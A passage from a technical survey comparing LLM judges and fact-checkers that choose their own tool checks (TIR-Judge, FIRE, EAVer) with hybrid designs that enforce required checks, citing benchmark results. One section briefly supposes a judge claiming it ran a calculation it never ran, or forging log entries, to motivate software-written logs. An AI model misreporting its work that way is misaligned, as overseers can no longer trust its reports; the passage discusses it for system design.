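The judge gets no reward just for running a program. It learns when code is useful from the scores of its own attempts. During training, it generates eight attempts at each prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If attempts at counting letters usually succeed with a program and fail without one, the judge will use programs more often on counting tasks. Training skips prompts on which all the attempts are right or all are wrong, since comparing them would provide little information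 about what works.

On safety and helpfulness prompts, by contrast, the judge isn't free to discover whether code helps, because a correct verdict reached with a program receives a tenth of the reward it would receive without one. Xu and colleagues added this rule to discourage unnecessary tool calls. The helpfulness and safety datasets supply 5,000 of the 26,361 training examples, or 19%. The judge also has a second set of prompts, worded for judging whether a response is harmless, that never mention code.

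The designers therefore limited this judge's discretion. They decided which kinds of prompt don't need code, and the reward trained the judge to follow that decision. Unlike a hybrid's rule, which requires checks, this one discourages them. It is also less strict, since a reward shapes the judge's habits but doesn't block a tool call after training. It could still lead the judge to skip a useful check. A question about a savings account might well count as general helpfulness, and a judge that has learned to avoid code on such prompts may not calculate the interest.

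Xu and colleagues trained two versions. They first trained TIR-Judge-Distill to imitate about 10,000 successful judgments by a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and then used reinforcement learning. They trained TIR-Judge-Zero without a stronger model, alternating between reinforcement learning and imitation of its own successful attempts. In choosing which attempts it would imitate, they preferred those that were short or used few tool calls, which was another way the designers pushed the judge towards fewer checks.

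The table below gives the percentage accuracy of 8-billion-parameter judges on two benchmarks. PPE Correctness covers mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, while IFBench focuses on instruction following. "Pairs" means choosing between two responses, and "single" means scoring each response separately.

| Judge | PPE, pairs | PPE, single | IFBench, pairs | IFBench, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
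| Qwen3-8B without tools | 65.5 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with Python | 65.7 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 27.1 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 73.0 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 68.4 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 75.7 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 66.8 |

Giving the untrained model Python barely helped it in one column and made it worse in the other three. After training, the model with Python beat the version without tools by wide margins. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, still had mixed results when judging pairs. With Python, it gained about three points on PPE but lost about three on RewardBench, a more general test. Xu and colleagues explain that Gemini sometimes made too many tool calls and failed to finish, so a judge that chooses its own checks can run too many as well as too few.

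Xu and colleagues report gains over judges trained to reason in text of up to 6.4% when scoring single responses and up to 7.7% when choosing between two. TIR-Judge-Zero scored slightly higher than RRM-32B, a text-only judge about four times its size, on PPE (75.7% against 75.3%) and much higher on IFBench, but lower on the other four benchmarks in the comparison.

On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several responses, TIR-Judge-Zero averaged 73.4%, close to Claude Opus 4's 76.5%. It was better at mathematics (84.1% against 74.9%) and much worse on factual questions (64.8% against 82.7%). These differences reflect its tool, a Python interpreter, which can calculate the interest in the savings answer but can't look up the bank's founding year.

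Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data without access to code. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and instructions, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. In another test, training only on chat or only on reasoning tasks generalized poorly to other tasks. Training on a mix of prompts, some that call for code and some that don't, worked better, which fits the idea that a judge needs experience of both kinds to learn to tell them apart. Neither experiment includes a judge that must run code on every prompt, so the results support giving a trained judge access to code but don't settle whether choosing when to use it is better than always using it. The accuracy tables also combine verdicts reached with and without code, so they don't show how often the judge skipped a program it needed.

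Reinforcement learning can also train a judge to choose where to search. The retrieval agent in *ToE* (2026), a system for verifying claims, has eight possible actions. It can search the general web, academic papers, Wikipedia, social media, Reddit or fact-checking sites, look specifically for counter-evidence, or stop. It can take at most five search steps per claim. Before learning begins, the agent here too follows rules written by its designers, based on the claim's category and how recent it is.

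### Evidence Chain Evaluation

Some discretionary judges can also decline to give a verdict. Evidence Chain Evaluation, the agent that Yang presented in July 2026, can use four tools over up to eight rounds: web search, two search engines for academic papers, and code execution. It then returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", with a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short explanation. It also labels the kind of source it relied on, from L1 for direct tests such as running code to L5 for the model's own memory. The model decides without a formula whether the evidence is good enough for a verdict, just as it decides when to stop searching.

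Yang compared the agent with three simpler setups of the same model, GPT-5.4, on 95 claims. One answered directly, one reasoned step by step without tools, and one could search the web repeatedly. Of the 89 claims the agent answered, it got 87 right (97.8%). It was uncertain about the other six, and counting these as failures lowers its accuracy to 91.6%.

The agent's caution didn't reduce wrong verdicts compared with plain web search. The agent and the search version each made two errors, although the search version answered all 95 claims. The model without tools made three errors. Five of the agent's six uncertain verdicts were based on ordinary web pages, forums or news, and Yang interprets this as caution about weak evidence. That may be right, but the agent relied on the same kind of source for most of the claims it did answer.

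The agent's confidence scores were also less reliable. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping verdicts by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a judge reports 90% confidence on 100 claims and gets 66 right, the gap is 24 points. The agent's error was 5.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the search version and 2.2 for the model answering directly. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which treats every uncertain verdict as wrong.

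The effect is easier to see in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives a claim and the truth, where lower is better. The agent scored 0.0385, the search version 0.0213 and the model answering directly 0.0310. Yang counted each uncertain verdict as a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the total before averaging, even when the caution was sensible. Without the six uncertain verdicts, the agent's score falls to about 0.024, close to the search version's. Leaving them out favors the agent, though, because they were the claims it found hardest.

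These results show that a discretionary judge can be very accurate on claims that its model mostly gets right on its own. They provide much less evidence about whether the judge can identify the claims it would get wrong on its own, because the model alone got only three wrong.

### Knowing when to check

The case for discretion depends on how well the judge can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose a judge would get 10 of 100 claims wrong from memory, and that a search always corrects an error. If it doubts exactly those 10, searching for them makes it as accurate as searching for all 100. If its doubts are unrelated to its errors, 10 searches will correct only one error on average. Real judges fall somewhere in between, and discretion is more valuable the more closely their doubts match their errors.

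The AVeriTeC test gives a rough idea of how often one agent was wrong when it chose not to search again. The agent asked for more evidence on 16 of the 63 claims and settled the other 47 after the first round. It gave 33 wrong verdicts in total, so at least 17 of those 47 were wrong, even if it also got all 16 of the others wrong. Many of these errors were probably avoidable, because the same model reached 87.3% accuracy when it received evidence selected by human annotators.

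Wang and colleagues also aim to search only when necessary, as in FIRE, but they don't trust a model's stated confidence. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, Gemini-2.5-Pro's stated confidence had a calibration error of 23.5 points. GPT-4o-mini's error was 39.4 points on HoVER, whose claims require combining several facts. Both models were overconfident. GPT-5.4's much smaller error on Yang's claims may reflect a better model, easier claims, or both.

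An alternative called PCC combines two signals, certainty and consistency. Certainty is usually |p(true) − p(false)|, the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the two verdicts. If the two most likely next words both point to the same verdict, certainty is set to 1. To measure consistency, the model writes one set of explanations assuming the claim is true and another assuming it is false. A separate model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction. For example, if the claim is that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model that knows the answer should mention Canberra under both assumptions.

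The two signals together determine what happens next:

- If both are high, the model answers from memory.
- If certainty is high and consistency is low, it searches for evidence on the points where its explanations conflict.
- If certainty is low and consistency is high, it works out what information is missing and searches for that.
- If both are low, it begins a longer search over several rounds.

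This could help with the savings answer. A model might be sure that $1,400 is right, but when told to assume the figure is wrong, it might mention compounding. The contradiction would trigger a search, which its stated confidence alone would not have done.

PCC made the largest difference for a weak model. With GPT-3.5-turbo on FELM-WK, a set of world-knowledge claims, F1 on false claims was 0.23 with FIRE and 0.66 with PCC. With the stronger GPT-4.1, the scores were 0.65 and 0.68. PCC also changes how the judge searches, so better-timed searches may not explain the whole gain. But PCC still scored higher in a comparison that kept FIRE's search method and changed only the confidence signal. The weak model apparently had access to much of the evidence it needed but often did not search for it.

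Even PCC can't catch an error that a model states with high certainty and explains consistently, such as a wrong founding year that it learned in training. Xie and colleagues reviewed 135 of FIRE's failures by hand and traced 16 to false information of this kind in the model's memory. They traced another 30 to missing, insufficient or wrong evidence, including cases where the model had gathered none.

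Larger models may not solve the problem by themselves. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study by Joren and colleagues in which small models often abstained or made mistakes even when they had enough evidence, while large models tended to answer when the evidence was insufficient. In another study they cite, small models working as search agents searched less often than large ones, despite having less knowledge to draw on.

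## The case for required checks on some kinds of claim

A short program can verify the interest figure in the savings answer, but no tool can settle whether the account suits most people. Supporters of hybrid judges would therefore require a check where a tool gives a nearly certain answer, as it does for arithmetic, the output of a program, format rules such as a word limit, and quotations from a document the judge can open. They see no reason to let the judge decide whether to use the tool in these cases, because a judge that finds $1,400 plausible is also likely to skip the calculation.

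For other claims, a required check can add noise, as when the mandatory pipeline looked up whether the account suits most people. Hybrid designs leave such claims to the judge, which can search, rely on memory or treat the statement as an opinion.

### A judge with a fallback

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge along these lines. Their "evaluation agent" reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. It decides on checks for a whole response, not for each claim:

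1. **Assess the domain.** A language model fills in a form about each response. For the fact checker, the form asks whether the text contains facts that a web search could check, whether it reads like a wiki page, whether it solves a maths problem, whether it gives a word count, and how likely a search is to help, from 0 to 5. The code and maths tools have one question each, about whether running code or careful checking of the maths might help.
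2. **Run the tools.** Ordinary software reads the form and runs each suitable tool once per response.
3. **Decide.** A model reads both responses with the tools' results and names the better one.
4. **Fall back.** If no tool suits either response, the agent skips steps 2 and 3 and returns the verdict of a plain judge without tools. If tools suit only one of the two responses, it falls back half the time, at random.

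The fact checker follows SAFE but drops the relevance test, since Findeis and colleagues wanted to count every false statement when comparing two texts. A model also sets the number of searches for each fact, up to three by default. The code tool is OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write and run its own tests. It passes only its final conclusion to the judge. The maths tool uses the same interpreter with different instructions, because the code tool worked poorly on maths in early trials.

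Once the form selects a tool, the judge can't skip it. But a language model fills in the form, and the model that makes the final decision can disregard the tool's results.

### What the tools added

Findeis and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the response known to be better, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The simple prompt is only an instruction to pick the better text. ArenaHard, a popular judging setup, has longer instructions and requires the judge to write its own answer for comparison.

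| Responses | Plain judge | Without tools | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH problems | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH problems | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 88% | 93% |

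To make the factual pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer 100 questions twice and then put one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, into one of the two answers. The agent scored 18 points higher than the simple prompt but only 2 points higher than ArenaHard. Better instructions alone had added 15 points. The agent fell back on the plain judge for only 2.2% of these pairs, so its score of about 80% hardly depended on which plain judge it used. A 2-point gain on 100 pairs is about two pairs, which is weak evidence for requiring fact checks when the judge already has a good prompt.

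The coding gains are more convincing. For each of 310 hard programming problems, Findeis and colleagues paired a correct solution with a failing one written by GPT-4. The plain judges chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the judges may have preferred code that resembled their own. Running the programs largely removed this preference, but the agent was still wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs. Running a snippet shows with near certainty whether its output matches the claimed one, but deciding whether a program works for every input depends on how good the tests are.

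The maths results were mixed. On 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the agents reached only about 56%, and ArenaHard without tools did better. One of these problems shows why checking calculations may not help. Carlos pays $90 to plant a lemon tree that earns him $7.50 a year after costs, and the problem asks how many years pass before he starts earning money. Both responses correctly divide 90 by 7.5 to get 12. One gives that as its answer, and the other adds a year because he only breaks even in year 12. The dataset counts 13 as correct. A calculator can't tell the responses apart because every calculation in both is right. On the 483 RewardMATH problems, the agent beat both plain judges, though the researchers ran it only once there.

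They also tested the agent on chat and safety prompts for which it had no suitable tool. It fell back on the plain judge for 73.9% of these pairs and lost less than two points of agreement. The largest loss came on simple coding tasks, where running code lowered agreement by up to 9 points. Plain judges of GPT-4's class already scored above 97% on those tasks, so a noisy test could correct few errors but introduce many. A rule for required checks therefore has to be based on how often the judge is wrong without the tool, as well as how reliable the tool is.

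In another test, Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search but left out the form and the other steps, so the model chose when to use the tools. On all four datasets, it did about as well as it had without tools, or worse. With the ArenaHard prompt, it often broke the required output format, so the software couldn't read a verdict. Earlier versions of the agent that left more decisions to the model had also been unreliable. These results favor required checks over optional ones, but only for a 2024 model that wasn't trained to use tools for judging. TIR-Judge improved much more when its designers trained it to use code, and newer models may need less guidance.

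### Adding checks to a preference score

Reward models used in training usually learn to predict which response people prefer, and they can favor long or polished text over accurate text. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, kept the preference score and added the results of checks. Their system, RewardAgent, computes

r(x, y) = λ · p(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y), summed over the checkers i in Aₓ.

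Here x is the user's instruction, y is the response, p is the preference score and aᵢ is the score from checker i. Aₓ is the set of checkers the router selects for the instruction. The weights λ and wᵢ are all 1. Suppose a polished response has a preference score of 0.8 and meets one of two format rules, so the format checker gives it 0.5 and its total is 1.3. A plainer response with a preference score of 0.6 that meets both rules totals 1.6 and ranks higher.

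RewardAgent has two checkers. The constraint checker lists the hard rules in the instruction, such as length or required keywords, and writes a Python function to test each one. If a function crashes, the model gets the error message and fixes the function. The score is the share of rules that the response meets. The factuality checker finds the main points on which two responses disagree, gathers evidence on them from a search engine or the model's memory, and scores both responses. This saves many searches, but the checker never tests an error that appears in both responses. That doesn't matter much for ranking them, but it would matter if the task were to accept or reject a single answer.

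RewardAgent, running on GPT-4o mini, averaged 72.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the preference model alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini alone. On pairs in which the worse response broke only one rule, its accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 59.5% for the preference model. The argument for hybrids implies a gain here, because a program can test many such rules directly. Peng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preferences from a version of RewardAgent. It scored 58.2% on an instruction-following test, compared with 52.7% after training on the preference model's choices.

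Searching for facts was less successful. When the factuality checker used Google instead of the model's memory, the average fell to 70.3%, and accuracy on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant results misled the checker. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because switching to search also moved two parts of the instruction-following benchmark by about 11 points in opposite directions. Either way, these results give little reason to require a search for every factual claim.

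### Choosing a tool by type of reasoning

*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) matches the tool to the reasoning that a problem requires. It first checks whether the solution is complete and consistent by listing the given conditions and separating the steps. It then uses Python for maths, a search engine for general knowledge or, for logic, a symbolic solver, which derives conclusions from formal statements. With the tool's help, it works out its own answer and compares it with the one given. Solving the problem again can expose a wrong setup that rechecking the written calculations would miss.

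The tool choices were very regular. Python accounted for 98.6% of tool use on MATH, a set of competition problems, while VerifiAgent used only search on a general-knowledge set and only the solver on a logic set. You et al. therefore class it as fixed-rule selection. But the model applies the rule without software forcing it to, so VerifiAgent is closer to a discretionary judge that chooses consistently than to a hybrid. The percentages are shares of tool use, so they don't show how often it used no tool.

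Han and colleagues then removed the tools and left the reading stage. Accuracy fell from 85% to 75% on MATH, from 84% to 78% on general knowledge, and from 77% to 74% on logic. Without tools, 25% of the MATH solutions the system accepted were wrong, compared with 14% with tools. But even in mathematics, the system accepted fewer of the correct solutions with tools (92%) than without them (98%).

### What router errors cost

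Peng and colleagues measured how much bad routing hurts performance by replacing RewardAgent's router with a fixed choice. They always used the factuality checker on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the constraint checker on IFBench, their instruction-following benchmark.

| Model behind RewardAgent | Benchmark | Its own router | Fixed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench | 73.1% | 76.7% |
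| GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | IFBench | 75.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | RM-Bench | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | JudgeBench | 52.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | IFBench | 66.9% | 68.5% |

Fixing the choice of checks in advance produced better results than letting the model choose in every comparison. The gain was 2 to 4 points with GPT-4o mini, but 13 and 20 points on the two factual benchmarks with Llama 3, a smaller model. With the right checker, the Llama version scored higher than the GPT-4o mini version on both, so its main weakness there was apparently choosing checks rather than carrying them out. The gap reflects both the useful checks the model left out and the irrelevant ones it added. The researchers already knew what each benchmark tested when they fixed the choice, an advantage that few real systems have.

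RewardAgent's router is also limited as part of a hybrid judge because it processes the user's instruction but not the response. If someone asks whether a savings account is a good idea, the chatbot may volunteer a compound-interest calculation that the router could not have predicted from the question. The form in Findeis and colleagues' agent avoids this problem because it concerns the response itself.

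That agent still made routing errors. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 failures in which the agent had used tools on chat and safety prompts, and found that it had used the wrong tool in nine. In some of these, the prompt was dangerous and the better response was a refusal, but the agent ran its fact checker and chose the more accurate answer. The plain judge was also wrong in six of the nine, so falling back to it would have fixed at most three. Because the sample includes only failures, these counts don't give the router's overall error rate.

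### A specification for the savings answer

The table below is a hybrid specification written for the savings example. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It adds one rule to the original question, a 150-word limit.

| Claim or rule | Required check | If the check contradicts it | If the check returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest becomes $1,400 | Compute the amount from the deposit, rate, term and compounding stated in the full answer | Mark false and reject the answer | Repair the program once, then mark unverified |
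| Output of the code snippet | Run the snippet and compare outputs | Mark false and reject the answer | Mark unverified and send to a person |
| Quotation from the report | Search the report's full text for the sentence | Mark false and reject the answer | Try another copy, then mark unverified |
| Answer has at most 150 words | Count the words with a program | Mark the rule as broken and lower the score | Repair the program once, then mark unverified |
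| Bank's founding year | None; the judge may search or use memory | The judge decides | Record a closed-book verdict |
| Account suits most people | None | Does not apply | Record as opinion |

Several entries are meant to prevent failures seen in existing systems. The interest program takes its inputs from the full answer because the extracted claim may have dropped the words "compounded yearly". It should also round its result to the same precision as the answer, because FacTool once rejected a correct division that the chatbot had rounded. If the answer had given $1,480, the program would round its own result of $1,480.24 to the nearest dollar and accept the answer.

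The last two columns separate evidence against a claim from missing evidence. If the judge searches the complete report and the quoted sentence isn't there, the quotation is false. If the report is behind a paywall, the quotation is unverified. "Unverified" must not count as a pass, since treating "not found" as support removed nearly all the benefit of *FineVerify*'s checks. It should not count as false either, because then a genuine quotation from an obscure report would make the answer fail.

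Under this specification, the judge must reject the answer because the interest figure is wrong, whatever it decides about the founding year. If the interest figure had been right and the founding year wrong, the result would depend on the judge. A bank's history seldom matters to a saver, but a designer who wanted to catch such errors could also require a search for dates, though this might introduce the noise that Peng and colleagues found.

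### Asking for a check and enforcing it

A designer could put this specification in the prompt and tell the judge to run every required check. The judge might still return a verdict without running a program, or write that it had done the calculation when it hadn't. FIRE's prompt, read literally, called for at least one search per claim, but GPT-4o-mini judged most claims in one test set without searching.

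The surrounding software can instead refuse a verdict until every required check has a logged result. In the savings example, the interest figure, the snippet, the quotation and the word limit all need checks. If the judge looks up only the quotation and then tries to accept the answer, the software refuses, lists the three missing checks, and lets the judge continue. After a set number of refusals, the software ends the run without a verdict, so the judge can't keep it going forever. A check that ran and returned nothing counts as logged, and the specification determines what follows.

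The software that runs the tools has to write the log, because a judge that could edit it could add entries for checks it never ran. Even a genuine entry proves only that a tool ran. A program that prints "1,400" would fill the entry for the interest figure without testing anything. A judge may also trust a log too much when important checks are missing from it. A stricter system would extract the deposit, rate and term in a separate step and then apply a fixed formula. This removes the judge's control over the calculation but still relies on a model to extract the right numbers.

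Designers also have to decide whether the judge may overrule a result. Findeis and colleagues' software runs the selected tools, but the final prompt only instructs the model to consider their output. FacTool is stricter and rejects the whole answer if one calculation fails. A strict rule stops the judge from excusing a wrong figure because the rest of the answer sounds good, but it also leaves the judge unable to correct a faulty check. One compromise would be to let the judge dispute a result only by running another check, which the software would also log.

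Xie and colleagues enforced a minimum number of searches in one FIRE experiment, but for every claim alike. Findeis, Peng, Han and their colleagues tested ways of choosing tools, but not software that blocks a verdict until it has a result for each claim that requires a check. Any benefit from such software is therefore inferred from how its parts work. The size of the benefit would depend on how often judges skip checks they are prompted to run.

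### Claims that escape the router

Critics of hybrids point out that the block protects only claims the router recognizes. If the router misses a calculation written in words, such as "grows by two fifths in a decade", the claim never enters R, so the software finds nothing missing and lets the verdict through. On this view, a hybrid moves the risky decision from the judge to the router. A mandatory pipeline can also lose a claim when it extracts the list, but a hybrid has to both find the claim and classify it correctly.

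Supporters reply that simple rules can do much of the routing. Software can send any sentence with a percentage, a currency amount or a word such as "half" or "double" to the calculator, and anything in quotation marks to a document search. Such rules miss unusual wordings, but they treat the same words the same way every time. A designer can also test them on old answers and add rules for the wordings they missed. The fixed choices in Peng and colleagues' experiment show how much a reliable rule can improve on a weak model's routing.

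Two recent studies also suggest that elaborate routing may add little. One of them, *ORACLE* (2026), describes a system that decides which model should handle a task and learns from a verifier's verdicts. On three groups of tasks, a verifier built for code patches gave every outcome the same verdict, so the system learned nothing from it. Choosing a verifier to suit each group brought gains of about 5 to 10 points, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. These results were within 1.5 points of those from using the best fixed verifier for each group, which a simple table could specify.

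In *RouteAudit*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 480 routers to choose among two or three verifiers for each of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. At the main price they set for verifier calls, none of the routers beat the best fixed choice. But the study was too small to rule out useful gains, and had only a 44% chance of detecting a true improvement of three points. All the verifiers also relied on language models' judgments and made many of the same errors, so switching between them could help little. Routing between a calculator and a search engine could matter much more.

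Broad rules can require unsuitable checks, which can make verdicts worse. Findeis and colleagues therefore recommend using each tool only where it is very likely to help. But a router designed to catch every claim that needs checking has to send more claims to tools. These aims conflict less if a tool can report that it doesn't apply and leave the verdict unchanged. A calculator that receives "the bank has half a dozen branches" can return "nothing to compute", whereas a search engine nearly always returns some text, which the judge may misread.

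Supporters would also check a random sample of the claims that the router did not send for checking. The sample is most useful for measuring how many claims the router misses. Suppose a person reviews 500 of 10,000 unrouted claims and finds 10 calculations. The router has probably missed about 200 in total, with a sampling range of roughly 110 to 360. The wording of the missed calculations also shows which rules to add. The sample catches few errors directly. If the router misses 5% of the calculations and the system checks 5% of the unrouted claims, 4.75% of the calculations still go unchecked.

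Rechecking only the claims that look doubtful may be more efficient, but a measure of doubt that takes little computation may be wrong about the same claims as the judge. *CoVeR* (2026) uses such a score to decide when to call a verifier, and tested whether the score could also identify the verifier's mistakes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score reached 0.36, but the test included too few mistakes to distinguish this from chance. Both the score and the verifier relied on how similar a claim was to the evidence, so misleading evidence could lead to errors in both. A random sample avoids this problem because a claim's chance of review doesn't depend on how convincing it looks.

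## Do judges that choose their checks miss more errors?

A judge can catch a false claim by checking it or by noticing the mistake while reading. Suppose it checks a false claim with probability q. It catches the error with probability d if it runs the check and with probability d₀ if it only reads. Its detection rate is then

D = q·d + (1 − q)·d₀.

With d = 0.9, d₀ = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the two parts are 0.36 and 0.30, so the judge catches 66% of the false claims. A mandatory pipeline sets q to 1 and catches 90%. The gap is (1 − q)(d − d₀), or 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Skipping checks therefore makes the judge miss many more errors only if it skips many false claims and checking them would have exposed errors it overlooked. If searching tends to confuse the judge, so that d is lower than d₀, the judge catches more errors by skipping checks.

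Because q counts only false claims, judges with the same coverage can have very different detection rates. Suppose a judge checks 40% of all claims. If it picks at random, q is 0.4 and D is 0.66. If it checks every false claim, D is 0.90. If the false claims are the ones that look most plausible, q might be only 0.1, which would lower D to 0.54.

The formula also doesn't show how hard d₀ is to measure. A judge skips the claims it feels sure about, so it may do much better or worse on them than it would by reading all the claims. d₀ is close to 1 if the judge skips false claims because it already knows they are false, and close to 0 if it skips them because it wrongly believes them. With d₀ = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, D drops to 0.42.

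### FIRE against SAFE

Xie and colleagues ran FIRE and SAFE on the same claims in 2024. FIRE lets the model decide whether to search, while SAFE runs a fixed number of searches for each claim. The table gives their detection rates and those of a version of FIRE that could not search.

| Test set | Model | SAFE | FIRE | FIRE without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA, 56 false claims | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
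| FacTool-QA, 56 false claims | GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| FELM-WK, 85 false claims | GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| FELM-WK, 85 false claims | GPT-4o-mini | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| BingCheck, 42 false claims | GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| BingCheck, 42 false claims | GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

When the results are converted into counts, SAFE caught about 119 of the 183 false claims with GPT-4o, and FIRE caught 114. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE caught 110 and FIRE caught 98, a difference of 12 claims, 11 of them from FacTool-QA.

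The formula helps explain the pattern if we use SAFE's detection rate for d and the rate without search for d₀. On FacTool-QA with GPT-4o-mini, searching raised detection from 0.48 to 0.79, and the formula gives FIRE's rate of 0.59 when q = 0.35. With GPT-4o, FIRE's rate corresponds to q = 0.74. These values of q are rough estimates because the two systems use different prompts. On BingCheck with GPT-4o, SAFE caught two fewer false claims than the model caught without searching, so skipping searches did not put FIRE at a disadvantage. Gaps of two or three claims could easily be due to chance.

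SAFE also wrongly flagged more true claims than FIRE did. On FacTool-QA with GPT-4o-mini, SAFE caught 44 false claims and raised 32 false alarms, while FIRE caught 33 and raised about 22. SAFE marks a claim as "not supported" when the search results don't back it up, which increases both its catches and its false alarms.

The FELM-WK results deserve less weight. Xie and colleagues reviewed FIRE's failures and attributed 36 of the 66 on FELM-WK to flaws in the test set. Some claims were only a name, some were too vague to judge or needed specialist knowledge, and some had the wrong label.

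Another result casts some doubt on the idea that skipped searches cause missed errors. On BingCheck, GPT-4o-mini searched far more often when it couldn't write out its reasoning. If skipped searches were the main problem, it should have caught more false claims in that condition. Over the three test sets, it caught about 99 without written reasoning and 98 with it, and on BingCheck it caught three fewer without it. This doesn't settle the question, because a model that can't reason in writing may also be worse at interpreting what it finds.

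### Requiring at least one search

Xie and colleagues' experiment with a minimum number of searches is closer to a clean test, because the system and the model stayed the same. With one required search, detection rose from 0.74 to 0.78, but precision on false claims (the share of flagged claims that were false) fell from 0.61 to 0.58, and recall on true claims (the share that FIRE correctly accepted) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The table converts these rates into approximate counts for the 631 claims and adds three other settings from the same study.

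| Setting | False claims caught (of 159) | False alarms (of 472) |
|---|---|---|
| Search optional | 118 | 76 |
| At least one search | 124 | 90 |
| At least two searches | 122 | 99 |
| Search optional, model told to be less strict | 122 | 90 |
| Search optional, stop after two similar queries or results | 122 | 79 |

Requiring one search caught six more errors and raised 14 more false alarms. Xie and colleagues kept search optional because it cost less and the required search didn't improve the F1 scores. But F1, which combines precision with recall, doesn't reflect how much each kind of mistake matters to a user. Leaving aside the price of the searches, requiring one is worthwhile if missing an error is more than 2.3 times (14/6) as bad as a false alarm. That trade might suit someone screening medical answers but not someone ranking chatbots.

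Even the gain of six is uncertain, because two of the other settings caught about four more errors than the original setup without requiring any search. Small changes to the prompt or the stopping rule therefore affected detection almost as much as requiring a search did. The experiment somewhat supports the claim that a judge misses more errors when it can skip searches, but the effect was small, at least for a 2024 model on claims that Xie and colleagues considered mostly simple.

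### A comparison with newer systems

*EAVer* compares SAFE and FIRE, both running on GPT-4.1, with its own judge, which has more discretion. The judge groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If every rating in a group is high, it labels the claims from memory. Otherwise, it runs one search for the group and summarizes the evidence in a short note that it can reuse for later claims.

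The comparison uses two sets of long answers, the VeriFastScore test set (22,532 claims) and FaStFact-Bench (6,954 claims labelled by people). VeriFastScore is also a pipeline that collects evidence for every sentence before a trained model extracts and labels the claims. The paper reports how often each system accepted unsupported claims, and the detection rates in the table are 100 minus those percentages.

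| System | VeriFastScore test set | FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without search | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 31.2% | 57.9% |
| SAFE with GPT-4.1 | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| FIRE with GPT-4.1 | 36.0% | 51.9% |
| VeriFastScore pipeline | 61.7% | 63.7% |
| EAVer, trained from Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 64.1% |

The best fixed procedure and the best discretionary judge caught similar shares of the unsupported claims. EAVer was about three points behind the VeriFastScore pipeline on one set and slightly ahead on the other. On FaStFact-Bench, FIRE caught far more than SAFE, which did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 without search. In the 2024 result on FacTool-QA, SAFE had caught more than FIRE.

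These rates are a poor basis for ranking the designs. The systems use different models, and EAVer and the VeriFastScore pipeline were both trained for this task. The rates also exclude any claim that a system failed to extract, so each system is scored on a different set of claims. On FaStFact-Bench, FIRE's list of claims matched the reference list much less closely than SAFE's did. On the other test set, the scores for SAFE and FIRE agree to within 0.01 points on all three measures, a coincidence left unexplained in the paper.

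A test within *EAVer* is more informative because it removes only the rule for skipping searches. Without that rule, the judge ran 7.65 searches per answer on FaStFact-Bench instead of 4.10, but its detection rate barely changed, from 64.1% to 63.9%. Removing the reusable notes lowered the rate to 59.7%, and removing the grouping lowered it to 60.6%. For this judge, organising the evidence mattered more than searching for every group.

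The result may depend on how the judge learned to rate its confidence. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote EAVer's training examples with access to the correct labels, and was instructed to set the confidence ratings so that ambiguous details went to a search. A model that is only prompted for its confidence hasn't had that training. Qwen3-8B, which EAVer was trained from, caught only about 10% of unsupported claims without search. With d₀ that low, a judge will probably miss any false claim it doesn't search.

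Even after training, the judge mislabelled some claims it was highly confident about. On the VeriFastScore test set, it correctly labelled 85.1% of its high-confidence claims, 80.4% of its low-confidence claims and 67.3% of its medium-confidence claims. Accuracy was lowest for medium-confidence claims even though a medium rating triggers a search. The researchers give the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search returns pages that mention both years, and the judge can easily misread them. Obscure names and technical terms tend to lead to narrower searches and clearer evidence.

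### Judges that caught every violation

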